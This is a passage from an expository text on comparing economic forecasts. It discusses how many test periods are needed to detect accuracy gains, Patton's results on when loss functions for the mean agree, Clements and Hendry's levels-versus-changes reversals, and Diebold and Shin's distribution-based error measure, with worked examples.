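| 0 | 0 | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

He concluded that detecting a 20% reduction in MSE, which is an 11% reduction in RMSE, typically takes more than 100 test periods, or over 25 years of quarterly data. But he reads an MSE ratio of 1.45 in his tables as a 45% reduction when it is a 31% reduction, which makes the requirement look somewhat stricter than it is. A true 20% reduction corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. Detecting it takes about 160 periods if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, but only a little over 40 if the correlation is 0.9 and successive errors are uncorrelated.

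Two models' forecast errors are often highly correlated because the same shocks hit both. This makes the models easier to compare, since the shared part of the errors largely cancels. Heavy tails matter most when the errors have little in common. With 40 periods and a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the required reduction rises from 41% to 55% for models with uncorrelated errors but stays at 21% when the correlation is 0.9.

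These percentages are minimums for the reduction observed in the test data. If the true reduction is exactly that large, the observed one will be smaller about half the time, so an evaluator who wants a good chance of detecting it needs a longer test.

In an example with real data, Ashley compared forecasts of US share price growth over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. A small time series model had an MSE 16% lower than a forecast of zero growth and 8% lower than a forecast of constant growth. The Diebold-Mariano test gave significance levels of 6% and 22% respectively, so neither improvement was significant at the 5% level, even with 24 years of forecasts.

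### When every loss function for the mean agrees

Even with unlimited data, the ranking can depend on the loss function. Some loss functions suit means and others medians, but rankings can differ even among those that suit the same one. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2014) asked when all the loss functions consistent for the mean, including squared error, rank two forecasters the same way.

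He proved that they do under three conditions. One forecaster must know everything the other knows, plus something useful. Each must use a correct model of the mean, given what that forecaster knows. And the models' parameters must be free of error, though in practice forecasters have to estimate them from limited data.

The proof starts from the general form of these loss functions given earlier, with φ again standing for any convex function:

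S(f, Y) = φ(Y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(Y − f)

Under the three conditions, each forecast f is the true mean given that forecaster's information, so Y − f averages zero whatever the forecast was. The last term drops out, and the expected loss is

E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(f)]

The better-informed forecast equals the other forecast plus movements that the less-informed forecaster couldn't predict. Adding these movements raises the average of any convex function, just as adding variance raises the average of x². The better-informed forecaster therefore has the lower expected loss for every convex φ.

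When any of the conditions fails, the ranking can change with φ. Patton shows this with a family of loss functions that has one adjustable constant, a:

S = (2/a²) × exp(af) × [exp(ae) − ae − 1]

As a approaches zero, this loss becomes squared error. Apart from the factor 2exp(af), it is the linear-exponential loss described earlier, with a in place of k. That factor moves the best forecast back to the mean, so an asymmetric loss doesn't always call for a biased forecast. The loss is still asymmetric with the factor included. If a is 1 and the outcome is 2, the loss is 14.8 for a forecast of 3 and 3.9 for a forecast of 1.

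In one of Patton's examples, two forecasters have different information. The outcome is the sum of three parts: a regular swing of +1 or −1 with equal odds, a crisis that subtracts 5 with a probability of 5%, and normal noise with a variance of 1. The "local" forecaster sees the swing coming but not the crisis, and the "crisis" forecaster sees only the crisis. Both make the best use of what they know. Their expected losses, worked out from Patton's formulas, are:

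| Loss function | Local forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| a = −0.5 (more weight on low values) | 5.72 | 3.46 |
| Squared error | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| a = 0.5 (more weight on high values) | 1.79 | 2.12 |

The crisis forecaster has the lower squared error, but a user who cares more about accuracy when the outcome is high should prefer the local forecaster. More data would not settle which is better, because each forecaster has information that the other lacks.

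Estimation error can make the correct model lose. Patton simulated 10,000 values of a series in which each value depends on the previous five, though only very weakly on the four older ones. One forecaster used the correct five-lag model, with parameters estimated from the latest 100 observations, and the other predicted no change. The no-change forecasts had lower squared error because their small mistake about the structure of the series did less harm than the estimation errors. The five-lag model won under loss functions that penalize over- and under-prediction unequally, once the parameter controlling the asymmetry was above about 0.5 or below about −0.5. A lower RMSE therefore doesn't show that a model is closer to the truth, only that its forecasts did better by that measure with the data available for fitting.

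### Two surveys of US inflation

Patton also compared two median forecasts of US consumer price inflation over the following year, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. He used 136 quarterly observations from 1982 to 2016. All three conditions are doubtful here, because nobody has a fully correct model of inflation, the data for estimating one are limited, and consumers may notice things that professionals miss.

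The professionals and consumers had almost the same average inflation forecast, 3.16%, when actual inflation averaged 2.76%. But the professionals' forecasts varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.28 percentage points compared with 0.69 for the consumers. The professionals had slightly lower squared error. The consumers did better when the loss function's parameter *a* was above about 0.5, which penalizes overpredictions more heavily.

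An evaluator can't assume that the ranking of two professional forecasters will hold under other loss functions, although it sometimes does. A small change from squared error was enough to reverse the ranking of forecasters 20 and 506. Forecaster 20 ranked higher when underpredictions counted for more than overpredictions, and lower in the opposite case. This fits their records, since forecaster 20 predicted 3.4% on average and forecaster 506 only 1.6%. But forecaster 510 beat forecaster 506 under every loss function that Patton tried.

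### Naming the loss function in advance

Gneiting's two remedies are to tell forecasters the loss function or to tell them only which quantity to forecast. Patton concludes that only the first is generally enough, because a forecaster with an imperfect model has to decide where it should fit best, and that depends on the loss function.

For example, suppose the outcome is X² plus noise, where X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster mistakenly fits a straight line. The best line is 2X under squared error, 4X − 3 under the loss with a = 0.25, and X + 0.75 under the loss with a = −0.5. When X is 3, the true mean is 9 and the three lines predict 6, 9 and 3.75. When X is −1, the true mean is 1 and they predict −2, −7 and −0.25. All three lines are attempts to forecast the mean, but they are less accurate at different values of X. A forecaster who fitted a line under one loss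 function and was judged by another could therefore lose to someone with a worse model.

Announcing the error measure before comparing models guards against the selective reporting that Armstrong and Collopy warned about. But Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, noted that even academic studies often don't specify their criteria in advance.

Choosing which criterion to announce is harder when users weigh forecast errors differently. Patton leaves open which of the loss functions for the mean is best in general. But announcing squared error as the criterion at least gives every forecaster the same task, even if some readers would have preferred another one.

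### Levels and changes

Economists who choose squared error as their measure must still choose which version of the series to score. They can forecast the price level or its change, and can calculate either forecast from the other. Clements and Hendry (1993) pointed out in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that models can rank differently on the two versions.

Suppose two forecasters, J and K, each predict a price index one and two periods ahead. J's errors are 1 and 1, and K's are 0.9 and −0.9. The starting value is known, so the error in the predicted change for the first period equals the error in the predicted level. For the second period, the error in the change is the second level error minus the first.

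| Forecaster | Errors in levels | RMSE, levels | Errors in changes | RMSE, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| K | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9, −1.8 | 1.42 |

K has a lower score than J on levels but a higher one on changes. J was too low by the same amount in both periods, so it predicted the second change exactly. K went from too low to too high, so it overstated that change by 1.8.

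The reversal can't happen with one-step forecasts, because subtracting the same known starting value from the forecast and the outcome leaves the error unchanged. With two steps, the MSE for the second change is

avg(e₁²) + avg(e₂²) − 2 × avg(e₁e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the level errors one and two periods ahead and "avg" is the average over many forecasts. The last term depends on whether the errors at the two horizons tend to go in the same direction. An MSE in levels ignores this.

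Clements and Hendry found that other transformations can change the winner too. A model may come first for two interest rates separately but lose to another model for the gap between them. They proposed a measure that avoids these reversals, the generalized forecast error second moment (GFESM). It arranges the average squares and products of the errors at all horizons in a matrix and takes the determinant. For one variable and two horizons, this is

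avg(e₁²) × avg(e₂²) − [avg(e₁e₂)]²

Replacing e₂ with e₂ − e₁ doesn't alter the result. For example, take two models with these averages over many forecasts:

| Model | One-step MSE | avg(e₁e₂) | Two-step MSE, levels | Two-step MSE, changes | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

Q is better in levels and P in changes, but P has the lower determinant in both cases. The determinant is the one-step MSE multiplied by the part of the two-step MSE that remains after the best linear prediction of the second error from the first. P's is lower because its second error is easier to predict once the first is known. But someone who has to commit today to a price two periods ahead doesn't yet know the first error, so they should prefer Q, which has the lower two-step MSE in levels.

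Armstrong and Fildes (1995) argued in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that Clements and Hendry had ignored other important criteria for an error measure, that their simulations had no obvious relationship to real data, and that earlier empirical studies had already shown the MSE to be an unsuitable basis for comparison. The first objection is persuasive, because a measure can be unaffected by transformations and still fail to match what users need. The third is weaker if it rests on studies that pooled series in different units, such as Armstrong and Collopy's. Changing one variable's units multiplies Clements and Hendry's determinant by the same factor for every model, so it can't change the models' ranking. But the determinant still uses squared errors, so large misses keep their extra weight.

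Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, also explain that the estimated determinant falls to zero when the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecast dates. J and K each have one forecast date and two horizons, so both score zero and the measure can't rank them. To compare forecasts of four variables over 13 quarterly horizons, an evaluator would need at least 52 forecast dates, or 13 years of quarterly forecasts. Even slightly above that minimum, the estimates are biased and imprecise. Hendry and Martinez propose a method that needs fewer dates and that usually ranked the models correctly in their simulations.

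Hendry (2008) conceded in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a later version of a 1993 lecture, that the case for a measure unaffected by transformations of the series, such as from price levels to inflation, is "not compelling". Most users can more simply score the version of the series that their decision depends on. A firm with a contract fixed in cash for two years should look at errors in the price level, while a union negotiating next year's raise should look at errors in inflation.

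### Comparing whole error distributions

An evaluator who doesn't know how much users lose from errors of different sizes could compare the full distributions of errors instead of choosing a loss function. One such comparison tests for stochastic dominance. For every threshold x, the evaluator calculates the share of each forecaster's errors that are larger than x in either direction. If one forecaster's share is never higher than the other's and is sometimes lower, that forecaster is at least as good for every user whose losses depend only on the size of the error and rise with it.

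C and D fail this test. All of C's errors and 10% of D's are larger than 0.7, but none of C's and 10% of D's are larger than 2. The ranking is still unsettled if we consider only users whose costs rise at least in proportion to the error, since absolute error favors D and squared error favors C. Diebold and Shin (2014), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Divergence from Zero*, think dominance is too strict ever to be likely in practice.

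They propose measuring how far each forecaster's errors are from perfection instead. Let F(e) be the share of errors at or below e. For a perfect forecaster, F is zero below e = 0 and jumps to 1 there. Diebold and Shin measure the area between this step and the forecaster's actual curve:

Area = ∫ F(e) de (below zero) + ∫ [1 − F(e)] de (above zero)

For D, the area below zero is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Half of D's errors are positive and one in ten is 3, so the area above zero is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.50. The total, 0.75, is D's mean absolute error (MAE). Diebold and Shin prove that the area always equals the MAE and argue that absolute error should therefore be more central than squared error.

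The argument is less neutral than it seems, because using the unweighted area is itself a choice. The paper also shows that if each part of the area is weighted by the slope of a loss function, the total is the expected value of that loss function. With the slope of squared error, 2|e|, D's total becomes 1.125, which is its MSE. Squaring the gap between the curves before adding it up gives a different measure. Forecaster A, who always missed by +1, scores 1.0 on it and C scores 0.5, although they have the same MAE and RMSE.

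Other methods use the forecasts as well as the errors. Patton cites Ehm and colleagues (2016), who showed how to check whether one forecaster beats another under every loss function for the mean. When one does, the choice among those loss functions doesn't affect which forecaster ranks higher. When the result is mixed, the check can show which users should prefer which forecaster, but not which users' needs should take priority.

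A full distribution also cannot supply information that the record lacks. If D misses by 3 points in a share p of quarters and by half a point in the rest, its expected MSE is 0.25 + 8.75p, which is below C's if p is less than 8.6%. One large miss in ten independent quarters is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any p from about 0.3% to 45%, a range that includes 8.6%.
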